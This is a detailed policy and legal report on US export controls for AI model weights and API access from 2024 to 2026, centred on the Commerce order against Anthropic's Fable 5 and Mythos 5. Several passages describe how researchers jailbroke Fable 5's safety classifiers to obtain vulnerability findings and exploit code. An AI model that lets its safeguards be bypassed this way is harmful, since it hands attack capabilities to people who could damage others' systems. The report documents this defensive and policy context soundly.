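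Officials were considering using the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report to Commerce when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. No model was known to have reached that level, although the research group Epoch AI thought Google's Gemini Ultra was close, so the restrictions would have applied to future models. One source said Commerce might choose a lower threshold and combine it with other factors, such as whether a model could design proteins useful for a weapon.

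Categories such as "computer vision" have no clear boundary, which had held up a general listing. A computing threshold solves that problem because a company can count operations. But it measures the computing used to train a model, which is only loosely related to what the model can do. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the threshold "a good temporary measure" until better tests of capability existed. He also estimated that China was only about two years behind in AI software, so any delay from the controls would probably have been short.

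Commerce chose to leave open models out of the plan, although Alan Estevez, who ran its export policy, had said in December 2023 that the department was looking at options for regulating them too. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued in Axios' *Inside the AI export controls debate* (2024) that closed-model software would be too difficult to track. He also expected the controls to hurt companies like OpenAI and help companies like Meta, which released its Llama models for anyone to download. If he was right, the controls would encourage developers to release their models openly, which officials cannot reverse.

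### The ENFORCE Act

On the day Reuters reported the plan, four House members from both parties introduced a bill to strengthen its legal basis. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority said in its *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over transfers of AI systems, so a company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license, and Americans could work in Chinese laboratories on dangerous AI "with no way for BIS to respond." This overstated the gap, because Section 4817 already let Commerce control emerging technologies, including by writing to a single company, though only after the process of identifying them. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024), Biden administration officials helped draft the bill, which was meant to protect future AI rules from legal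 challenge.

The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), a bill in the U.S. Congress, defined a "covered artificial intelligence system," including its weights, as one that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, or that "could foreseeably be modified" to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards. The bill's examples of such tasks were helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Commerce would have had a year to write a final definition. The President could also have required Americans anywhere in the world to get a license for work supporting such a system.

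The bill as introduced had no exemption for open models, and two of its provisions would have made them easier to control. One would have let the President require licenses even for items "not subject to control" under ECRA, which could include published ones. The other would have amended the IEEPA exemption for informational materials, which does not cover exports controlled under certain provisions of a 1979 act that Congress has since repealed. The sponsors described this as updating an outdated reference, but the new text would have denied the exemption to anything controlled under the section of ECRA that contains Commerce's main export-control powers. Reuters reported that this would remove obstacles to regulating open-source AI. As a reason officials might want to do so, it cited a March 2024 report in Chinese state media that quoted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as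 stating that most Chinese models were built using Llama.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, its chairman, Michael McCaul, who was the bill's lead sponsor, told colleagues that the bill would allow controls on closed systems without affecting open-source ones. A coalition of think tanks and advocacy groups gave a similar assurance in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Coalition Letter* (2024), arguing that BIS already exempted published technology and that nobody would build open systems specialized for work such as bioweapon design. But the exemption was a regulation that Commerce could change, and the second argument did not address general-purpose models that users adapt after release, which the bill's definition expressly covered.

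Civil-liberties groups took the opposite view. In a letter to the committee, the ACLU (2024), the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute warned that the bill would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. They doubted that the exclusion for published software would help, because developers often release models for research only or forbid harmful uses, and such terms might count as restrictions on further sharing. Whether they did would probably depend on the license, since a developer can forbid some uses and still let everyone pass the model on. The groups also argued that open architectures, software frameworks and research had driven much of the progress in AI. Supporters of controls could cite the same history as evidence of how much open release helps rivals.

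The groups objected on First Amendment grounds that the bill was not tailored to specific harms, since the dangers it listed were only examples. They wrote that they knew of no evidence "beyond 'speculative supposition'" that AI appreciably increased these risks. Their claim concerned the models of early 2024, and a court would consider the evidence available when it heard a case.

SIIA objected on behalf of software companies that licensing would delay American releases and create an opening for foreign firms with weaker safety practices. It also claimed that licensing suited AI badly because models are "constantly learning and adapting." A model's weights stay fixed until someone trains them further, although frequent new versions could mean frequent license applications. SIIA pointed out, more convincingly, that no agreed tests existed for the dangers the bill described. Without them,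 officials and companies could reasonably disagree about whether the bill covered a given model.

The committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 3 on May 22, 2024, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, as Akin's *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions* reported, and the coalition was still urging the House to pass it in September. AIP's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* (2024) lists no action after the committee vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Commerce issued its license requirement for closed weights the same month without the new authority. Its powers came into question again in June 2026, when four members of Congress from both parties asked which legal authorities it had used against Anthropic's models,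 according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

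## The license requirement for closed model weights, 2025–2026

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce introduced a license requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The requirement was a small part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about chips. The rule took effect on January 13, but companies had until May 15 to comply, and on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The exclusions from the license requirement matter most to the dispute over open publication, because to write them Commerce had to decide when a freely available model makes a license pointless.

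### What needed a license

The rule added a control list entry, ECCN 4E091, for the "parameters" (essentially the weights) of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, counted toward that total, but collecting and preparing the training data did not.

BIS chose to control weights because an adversary can often get a model's architecture and code elsewhere. Developers publish many architectures and much of the supporting code, and a competent team can reverse-engineer others. Training comparable weights would require thousands of advanced chips for several months. Anyone who has the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping someone make, for example, a biological weapon.

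ECCN 4E091 required a license to export the weights of certain closed models to any country. This applied, for example, to an American developer's closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations. A new license exception covered companies headquartered in 18 foreign destinations: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A German carmaker could receive the weights without a license, either at home or at a plant in Brazil, if it adopted certain security measures. A Brazilian bank could not use the exception, even for its office in Frankfurt. Neither could a Polish company, although Poland belongs to the EU and NATO. Nobody could use the exception to send weights to Macau or to a country in Country Group D:5, such as China.

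The Brazilian bank's supplier could still apply for a license, but BIS would presume denial. The preamble is inconsistent about how widely this applied. In one passage, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights, because even one diversion could be disastrous. In a later, more detailed passage, it wrote that it would presume approval for the 18 destinations. BIS probably meant the later passage to apply. The difference would rarely have mattered, since most companies based there could use the exception.

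BIS waived the license requirement for deemed exports to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 destinations. A Chinese engineer at a San Francisco laboratory could therefore work on the weights without a license.

BIS wanted to control where companies stored the weights. It did not restrict API access, and it wrote that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models through applications and APIs.

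### Weights trained abroad on American chips

Commerce also extended the foreign direct product rule from physical goods to model weights to claim authority over some weights that foreign companies trained in their own countries. BIS treated the chips and servers in a data center as "major components" of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. If the EAR covered the chips, they also covered the weights of any closed model that a company trained on those chips with 10^26 operations or more.

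Under this provision, an Indian developer that trained such a model on Nvidia chips in Mumbai would have needed an American license to sell the weights to a customer in Jakarta, or even to another company in India, because the requirement also applied to transfers within a country. Fine-tuning the model on other chips afterwards would not have removed the need for a license. But the developer would have needed no license to publish the weights on a public website, where customers in Jakarta, Mumbai and Beijing could download them.

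BIS would probably have struggled to detect a private sale of model weights between two foreign companies, since the weights do not pass through customs. It relied partly on the owners of the chips. Foreign companies that bought chips under the new exception had to certify that they would not rent customers from outside the listed destinations enough computing power to train a 4E091 model. BIS also warned American cloud providers about customers whose parent companies were based outside those destinations. If such a customer trained a 4E091 model on a provider's servers, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. A provider that ignored the warning risked being treated as an accomplice to a violation.

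### Why Commerce left open weights out

Published material was already outside the EAR, and BIS said that leaving open weights out of the license requirement was consistent with its general practice. It also gave reasons specific to AI, including that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce and other departments judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they had been trained with less computing power and partly because developers of closed models had better methods that they kept secret. BIS judged that, for now, the benefits of open weights to small research groups and companies outweighed the risks.

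Most of these reasons depended on the state of the technology in January 2025. An open model might soon pass 10^26 operations, and the gap in ability might close. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks, but the rule had no mechanism for controlling an open model that turned out to be dangerous, so Commerce would have had to write a new rule. The only automatic adjustment in the rule released closed models from control as open ones improved.

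### The exclusions in numbers

BIS described two exclusions in notes to ECCN 4E091. One covered closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, as judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A company that trained a model from scratch and kept the weights private needed a license to export them only if it had used at least 10^26 operations and at least as many as it would take to match the best published model.

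The exclusion for private versions of open models let a company take published weights, train them further, and keep the result secret. The added training could use up to 2×10^25 operations or 25% of N, whichever was higher. The law firm Perkins Coie's client alert *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the fixed allowance as 2.5×10^25, but the examples below come out the same with either figure.

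The table assumes that open and closed developers are equally efficient, so N equals the number of operations used to train the best open model.

| Best open model (N) | Private model | Total operations | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10^25 | Trained from scratch | 2×10^26 | Yes |
| 3×10^26 | Trained from scratch | 2×10^26 | No, because the total is below N |
| 5×10^25 | Open model plus 1×10^25 | 6×10^25 | No, because the total is below 10^26 |
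| 5×10^25 | Open model plus 6×10^25 | 1.1×10^26 | Yes, because the allowance is 2×10^25 |
| 3×10^26 | Open model plus 5×10^25 | 3.5×10^26 | No, because the allowance is 7.5×10^25 |
| 3×10^26 | Open model plus 1×10^26 | 4×10^26 | Yes |

The developer of the closed model in the first two rows would need a license only until somebody published a model trained with 3×10^26 operations. The fifth row shows why BIS needed the allowance for fine-tuning. Any private version of the best open model has had more total training than the original, so without the allowance a company that made small changes to a free model would need a license to share the result with its own subsidiary in Brazil.

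In practice the calculation would have been harder, because developers aren't equally efficient. N is the number of operations needed to match the best open model, which can differ from the number its developer used. An open developer might use 3×10^26 operations to train a model that a leading closed laboratory could match with 1.5×10^26. N would be 1.5×10^26 if BIS measured it by the closed laboratory's methods, and the closed model in the first two rows would still need a license. N could be 3×10^26 if BIS used ordinary methods, in which case the closed model would not need one. BIS's description of the exclusion does not specify whose methods count. Companies could classify their own models, ask BIS for a ruling, or rely on a technical opinion from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

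BIS's plain-language summary of this exclusion also differs from the test. The summary describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the test counts training operations. A model from a failed training run that used 4×10^26 operations would still need a license, even if it was worse than an open model.

### What Commerce conceded

BIS explained that once a stronger open model is available, people who want to misuse AI "will have no incentive to divert" a weaker closed one. It gave a similar reason for setting the threshold no lower than 10^26. Weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them "would be ineffective." Commerce thus wrote the critics' central argument into the regulation. The open model's origin made no difference, so if a Chinese laboratory published the best model in the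 world, American companies could export every weaker closed model.

The concession covered only closed models no better than an openly available one, so it is not evidence that controls on the strongest closed models are futile. Its effect depends on how officials compare models. An aggregate of common benchmarks could rank an open model above a closed one that is much better at breaking into computer systems. The closed model could then be exported without a license, despite having the ability that officials feared most.

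*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the rule "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions, including the one for published weights. That is an overstatement, since the exemption for a weaker open model would not help an adversary who wanted a stronger closed one. A better argument is that developers were already guarding their best weights closely, as BIS acknowledged, so few wanted to make the sales that the presumption of denial would have blocked. The security conditions might have mattered more, because American companies store weights in foreign data centers to serve customers there.

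### Training operations as a measure of capability

The final rule dropped the additional factors that Commerce had considered in 2024 and used the number of operations alone. BIS cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its size and the amounts of data and computing used to train it. Developers also set a computing budget before training starts, so a company would know in advance whether it was building a controlled model, while benchmark scores are available only after training.

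BIS claimed that more computing goes with better performance for "a fixed model architecture," but architectures and training methods keep changing. BIS itself attributed the lead of closed models partly to their developers getting more ability from the same computing. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given performance every year, a laboratory could match a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using only 5×10^25 a year later, and the new model would need no license.

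Counting training operations also misses other sources of a model's ability. If a developer distilled a stronger model by training on its answers, the operations used to produce those answers would arguably not count, because the rule excluded the collection of training data. A developer can also have a model use more computing on each question after training, which often improves the answers without adding training operations. In response to problems like these, BIS said only that it would consider better measures as they became available.

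The threshold can also cover too much. According to BIS, leading developers scale up their largest models several-fold each year. At a fourfold annual increase, a developer that trained with 10^26 operations in early 2025 would be using 1.6×10^27 two years later, and a model at the original threshold would be well behind the leaders. Its owner would still need a license unless an open model had caught up. A defender of the rule could answer that an older model is still worth controlling if nothing comparable is openly available.

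The best defense of the threshold is that it only selected the few models for officials to examine, but this defense would be stronger if the rule had called for case-by-case review. Under a presumption of denial, the amount of computing used to train a model did much to determine whether the Brazilian bank could have it, even if the model was poor at every task that worried officials. A threshold chosen in January 2025 might have been a reasonable filter for one or two generations of models, but the rule gave it more weight than the evidence supported.

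### From non-enforcement to rescission

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying that its requirements would have stifled American innovation (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Chipmakers, Microsoft and the European Commission had objected to the limits on chips and the ranking of countries, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News as *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the rule signaled to 120 nations that they could not rely on the United States for AI. The public dispute had little to do with weights, and officials offered no separate argument against the weights provisions when they rescinded them along with the chip provisions.

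The weights requirement remained in the regulations for the next 18 months but was not enforced. The blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) quotes an official agenda in which BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the framework, without naming them. BIS sent a replacement to other agencies for review in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. The draft would have made large chip exports conditional on foreign investment in American data centers or on security guarantees, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). Even chip exporters were unsure which rules applied. In May, BIS had to clarify that a 2023 requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered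 Entities* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decision B-337935 of May 12, concluded that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to both houses of Congress and to GAO before they take effect. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18.

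GAO's conclusion concerned the press release, though people sometimes cite the decision as a finding that the Diffusion Rule was still law. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) went further than GAO and inferred that the rule "remains legally in effect" because Commerce had taken no valid action to excuse companies from it. This inference is sound, since announcing that a regulation won't be enforced does not repeal it. A company that exported 4E091 weights was relying on a press release that a later administration could withdraw.

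ECCN 4E091 was therefore probably still in the regulations when Commerce ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to stop foreign use of its two models. It would have been of little use to Commerce, because the order covered access through an API and by Anthropic's foreign employees, and the Diffusion Rule had restricted neither.

Commerce released the formal rescission in mid-November 2026 as part of its rule on rented computing power. Summaries of the rule focus on chips and data centers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that it rescinds the Diffusion Rule and was scheduled to be published and take effect on November 19. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) says it rescinds the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule. Those regulations include ECCN 4E091 and the product rule for weights trained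 abroad, § 734.9(l), so both should be gone. But BIS had once planned to rescind only part of the Diffusion Rule, so an exporter of weights would be wise to check that the entry is gone from the current control list.

If the Diffusion Rule's license requirement no longer applies, companies can again send the weights of most closed models to a Brazilian customer without a license, as they could in 2024. The number of operations used in training doesn't matter, but Commerce can still require a license by sending a company an is-informed letter. The Diffusion Rule was never enforced, so its history provides no evidence about whether a license requirement for weights would have delayed anyone.

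## The June 2026 order treating API access as an export

The AI Diffusion Rule, the broadest control the Commerce Department had written for AI models, still let people everywhere use American models through APIs. On June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic it needed a license to let any foreign person use two of its models. Whether export law gives Commerce this power depends largely on what leaves the country when someone abroad uses a model.

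### What crosses the border in one request

Suppose a programmer in Toronto uses an API to ask an American model why her code runs slowly. Her software sends the question, the code and a key identifying her account to a data center in Virginia. The provider checks the key and may screen the request for signs of misuse. The model then produces an answer on the data center's chips, and the provider sends the text back to Toronto. The question and the code have entered the United States and the answer has left it, but the model's weights and source code have stayed in Virginia. (A provider that answers Canadian customers from a data center in Canada has already exported the weights, but that is a separate transaction.)

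Export law covers items that a company sends abroad and technology or source code that it releases to foreign persons at home. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

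The programmer has received an answer, but not the model, its weights or its source code. The answer itself could still be technology. If a model used unpublished engineering data to explain how to build a lathe on the control list, sending that answer to China could need a license, just as emailing a drawing would. Most answers contain public information or nothing that the control list covers. On this reading, export law applies to some answers because of what they contain, but not to the use of the model.

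### The cloud opinions and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS had already considered similar services in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to companies that ask how the regulations apply to them. In 2009 it concluded that a cloud company does not export anything merely by selling foreigners the use of its computers over the internet. In 2011 it concluded that a cloud company needs no deemed-export license when its foreign administrators come across a customer's controlled data, because the customer is the exporter of that data. It issued a third opinion in 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on the opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026.

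The opinions predate models that can write working software on request, so BIS could argue that it never considered such a service. But it based the opinions on what the provider transfers, not on how powerful the service is, and a company that offers a model through an API transfers no more of its product than one that offers an online spreadsheet.

The same reasoning let Chinese companies rent chips that they could not legally buy. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* explains that lawmakers introduced the Remote Access Security Act in response. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, and it was still pending when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown infers that Congress thought BIS lacked this authority. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, and BIS's own opinions are better evidence. An unpassed bill shows only what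 its sponsors wanted, and legislators sometimes propose to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

### From release to shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that they could use it defensively under a program called Project Glasswing. On June 9 the company released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, with stricter ones, went to the public.

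One of Fable 5's main safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block the model's answer if the request or the answer looks dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes, and users can sometimes trick them, which is one form of "jailbreaking." According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company therefore set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

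Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Reddie writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the administration. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

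Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived late on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get an individual license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

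Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. An email address, a payment card and an internet connection do not prove citizenship, so they would not reliably distinguish a Canadian working in California from her American colleagues. A business customer's software may also send requests from hundreds of employees through one account. Some of this software switches automatically to the newest model, so a company could be using Fable 5 without having chosen it, as National Law Review warned. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its other models available.

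The shutdown affected many people with no connection to a hostile government. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In a letter quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, security experts complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders." The order also required a license for Anthropic's own foreign employees.

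Foreign developers quickly used the episode in their marketing. Lawfare regards three models as responses to the order: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen that Rio de Janeiro's city government published on June 14, and Fugu Ultra, which the Japanese company Sakana advertised as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls." That is believable for the advertising, including GLM-5.2's, but announcements do not show how many customers left Anthropic.

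### Two accounts of the weakness

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could jailbreak the models, but it published little evidence. Lutnick's letter referred to possible use by foreign military intelligence without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release.

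Press reports also connected the order to China, but their accounts differ. In one, a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, and officials worried that an adversary could copy its abilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this account has a single source and that Anthropic denied that anyone had raised the issue with it. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, which also relies on anonymous sources, reports that the concern was that such a group might get access through the jailbreak. The difference matters because fixing Fable 5's classifiers would not stop a group that had got into Mythos by some other route.

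Anthropic called the finding narrow. In the company's own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, inexpensive models. An outside researcher who had read the findings took a similar view, telling reporters that Amazon's researchers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI," according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

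If these tests are accurate, an attacker gained very little from the jailbreak as Amazon described it. But they can't rule out that someone could have extended the method to reach the model's more dangerous abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that these abilities are considerable, claiming that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled humans. It also concedes that probably no model can be fully resistant to jailbreaks, although by June 30 nobody had found one that unlocked a wide range of Fable 5's harmful behaviors. An official could therefore accept all of Anthropic's results and still worry about future jailbreaks.

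### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15. Commerce first relaxed the order on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that adequate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Commerce dropped the license requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bove reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

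Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline for everyone. That made sense if officials cared mainly about who was using a model, because they could vet Mythos 5's partners but not the public. It also shows that they did not consider foreign nationality dangerous in itself, since a Chinese engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web reports that in exchange, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security problems and fix them, tell officials about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models. It also promised to give officials earlier access to major new models, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Part of this continued the testing that the company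 had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the government, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong," according to Anthropic. If Anthropic's summary is fair, the department's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, whose weakness had prompted the order.

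### The letter's legal grounds

Commerce has regularly sent chip companies private letters requiring licenses for particular Chinese customers, often before writing a public rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this letter was unprecedented. Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies, and on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which concerns foreign military intelligence.

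#### Emerging technology

Section 4817 applies to technologies that officials have identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. In a June 18 letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had completed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that is-informed letters don't need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that license applications do. That is true of such letters, but it doesn't explain how the models became an identified emerging technology under section 4817.

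It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" under the EAR. Mayer Brown points out that the letter does not name any controlled item that the models are necessary to develop, produce or use. The regulations' definition of "technology" has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but the word did not originally refer to AI.

The argument that access counts as an export is stronger for model weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, treats the weights as the actual technology. An employee who works with them directly has probably received that technology, while a customer who only sends prompts never receives the weights. Commerce therefore had its best legal argument for restricting some of Anthropic's foreign employees, whom it exempted for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

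#### Military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but objects to using this provision to impose a license requirement covering every foreign person in every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist.

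Commerce could reply that a ban limited to China and Russia would be easy to evade, because an intelligence officer could pose as a customer in Singapore or buy access from a reseller. This is a serious argument for screening customers in other countries, but it does not support requiring a license for Anthropic's Canadian employees, whose identities the company already knew. The argument would also apply to any powerful online service.

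The EAR contain a narrower restriction that applies whether or not something counts as an export. Americans need a license to provide certain support, including services, to military-intelligence users in the listed countries. Commerce could have sent Anthropic a letter based on that restriction, requiring it to screen for particular customers or warning signs. Commerce might have considered this too slow or too easy to evade, but the letter would have been much easier to defend in court.

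#### Access as a release

Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. If Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code, it is unclear what Anthropic has released to them.

Commerce's best counterargument is that distillation can copy a model's abilities, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing to its models. The Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

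The analogy is limited because object code sent abroad is still an export, so the exclusion helps only with foreign users in the United States. A better response is that distillation requires a very large number of answers. The risk of distillation would therefore justify controls on customers who collect answers in bulk, but not on a lawyer in Toronto who asks a few questions a day.

Rozenshtein has suggested that Commerce could treat individual answers as technology when they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This theory fits the regulations better, since a provider clearly sends its answers to users. The control list already covers some technology for developing "intrusion software," with an exclusion for ordinary vulnerability disclosure, so detailed instructions for an attack might qualify. But the letter imposed a license requirement on the models themselves, regardless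 of what a user asked them to do.

Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, since the company never let the public copy the models. The exclusion would have applied if Anthropic had posted the weights online, so it gives more protection to a release that the developer can't reverse than to API access, which Anthropic ended within hours.

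Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been a much better basis for the order. Treasury already prohibits providing some cloud services to Russia, but IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might cover a model's answers. Harvard Law Review describes this exemption as a limit that the EAR lack, but it may also have mattered to Commerce, because section 4817 incorporates it.

Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. On the public record, the letter has a plausible legal basis for controlling direct access to weights, but its basis for controlling ordinary API use looks weak. Commerce would have had to persuade a court that its own opinions on cloud computing did not apply.

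### The lawsuit, the hearing and the effects

The only reported court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Legion used Fable 5 in its product and employed Canadian programmers in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asking the judge to cancel the order. ECRA exempts most Commerce decisions from the usual court review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion argued that the order went beyond both ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also claimed that the models' outputs were protected informational materials.

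Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court did not rule on whether API access is an export. Anthropic negotiated over the letter instead of suing, which HSF Kramer sees as a sign that cooperation may be faster than litigation. It probably was for Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. Other companies still face an untested interpretation from Commerce.

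Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he disputed that a competitor's complaint had led to it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. He would not confirm or deny a report that Jassy had contacted the White House. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He did not describe what CAISI had found before June 12, so it is unclear from his testimony whether officials had tested Amazon's claims before they acted.

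Some observers suspected a political motive for the order because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. A federal judge struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court upheld another in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Neither case concerned the export order. No public evidence shows that retaliation caused the order, but the suspicion was hard to dispel because the letter was secret.

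The Congressional Research Service focused on the order's economic effects and did not assess its legality. It noted reports that the sudden loss of the models had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. It also described concern that the opaque way Commerce reversed the order would discourage investment, and suggested that Congress consider how restrictions on particular models affect the reliability of AI companies' revenue.

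The direct cost to Anthropic was probably modest. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion in May, or roughly $2.3 billion over 18 days. The suspension must have cost much less than that, because customers could still pay for Anthropic's other models. Losses from customers planning around a possible repeat are harder to estimate and could continue much longer.

### Added risk or dangerous ability

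A government needs a test for deciding which models to control, and Hoefer describes two. Under the added-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do substantially more than it can with the tools it already has. Under the capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify controlling a model, even if other models share it. The added-risk test resembles the foreign availability question that section 4817 tells officials to consider.

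The argument for the added-risk test is that controlling something adversaries already have costs American companies sales and protects nobody. Hoefer thinks critics underestimate the argument for the capability test, which is that officials who wait for proof that an ability is new may act too late to stop it from spreading. He also expects agencies to drift toward the capability test because it is easier to administer. Officials only have to test one model for a dangerous ability, but to measure added risk they also need to know what every other model can do.

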